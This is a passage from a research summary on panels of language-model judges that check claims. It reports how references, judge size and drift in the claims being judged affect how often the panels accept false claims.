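- **Scientific claims.** Without references, all three judges accepted 10 of 190 false claims from the SciFact dataset. With references, they accepted none unanimously, but their remaining individual errors were still correlated.
- **Larger judges.** A panel with 27 to 72 billion parameters per judge unanimously accepted 21 of the same 190 claims, so larger models did not solve the problem.
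- **Poor references.** When a basic search program chose the references for the scientific claims, the acceptance of false claims fell from 21.1% to about 2%. Acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%.
- **Claims that contradict themselves.** Giving the judges references for every claim raised the acceptance of false claims from 1.3% to 13.8%. A reference can distract a judge from an error in a claim's own logic.

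A panel can also pass the check and later become unreliable when the claims it judges change. Zhou and Lin started with self-contradictory claims, on which the panel did well, and gradually replaced them with other kinds of false claim. Once all the false claims contained corrupted numbers, the panel accepted 42.9% of them, and its earlier result had not indicated this. Retesting on a new labelled sample would have helped, but more for some errors than others. When a tenth of the false claims were of the new kind, retesting flagged the panel in nine of ten trials for corrupted numbers, four for scientific claims and three for corrupted names.
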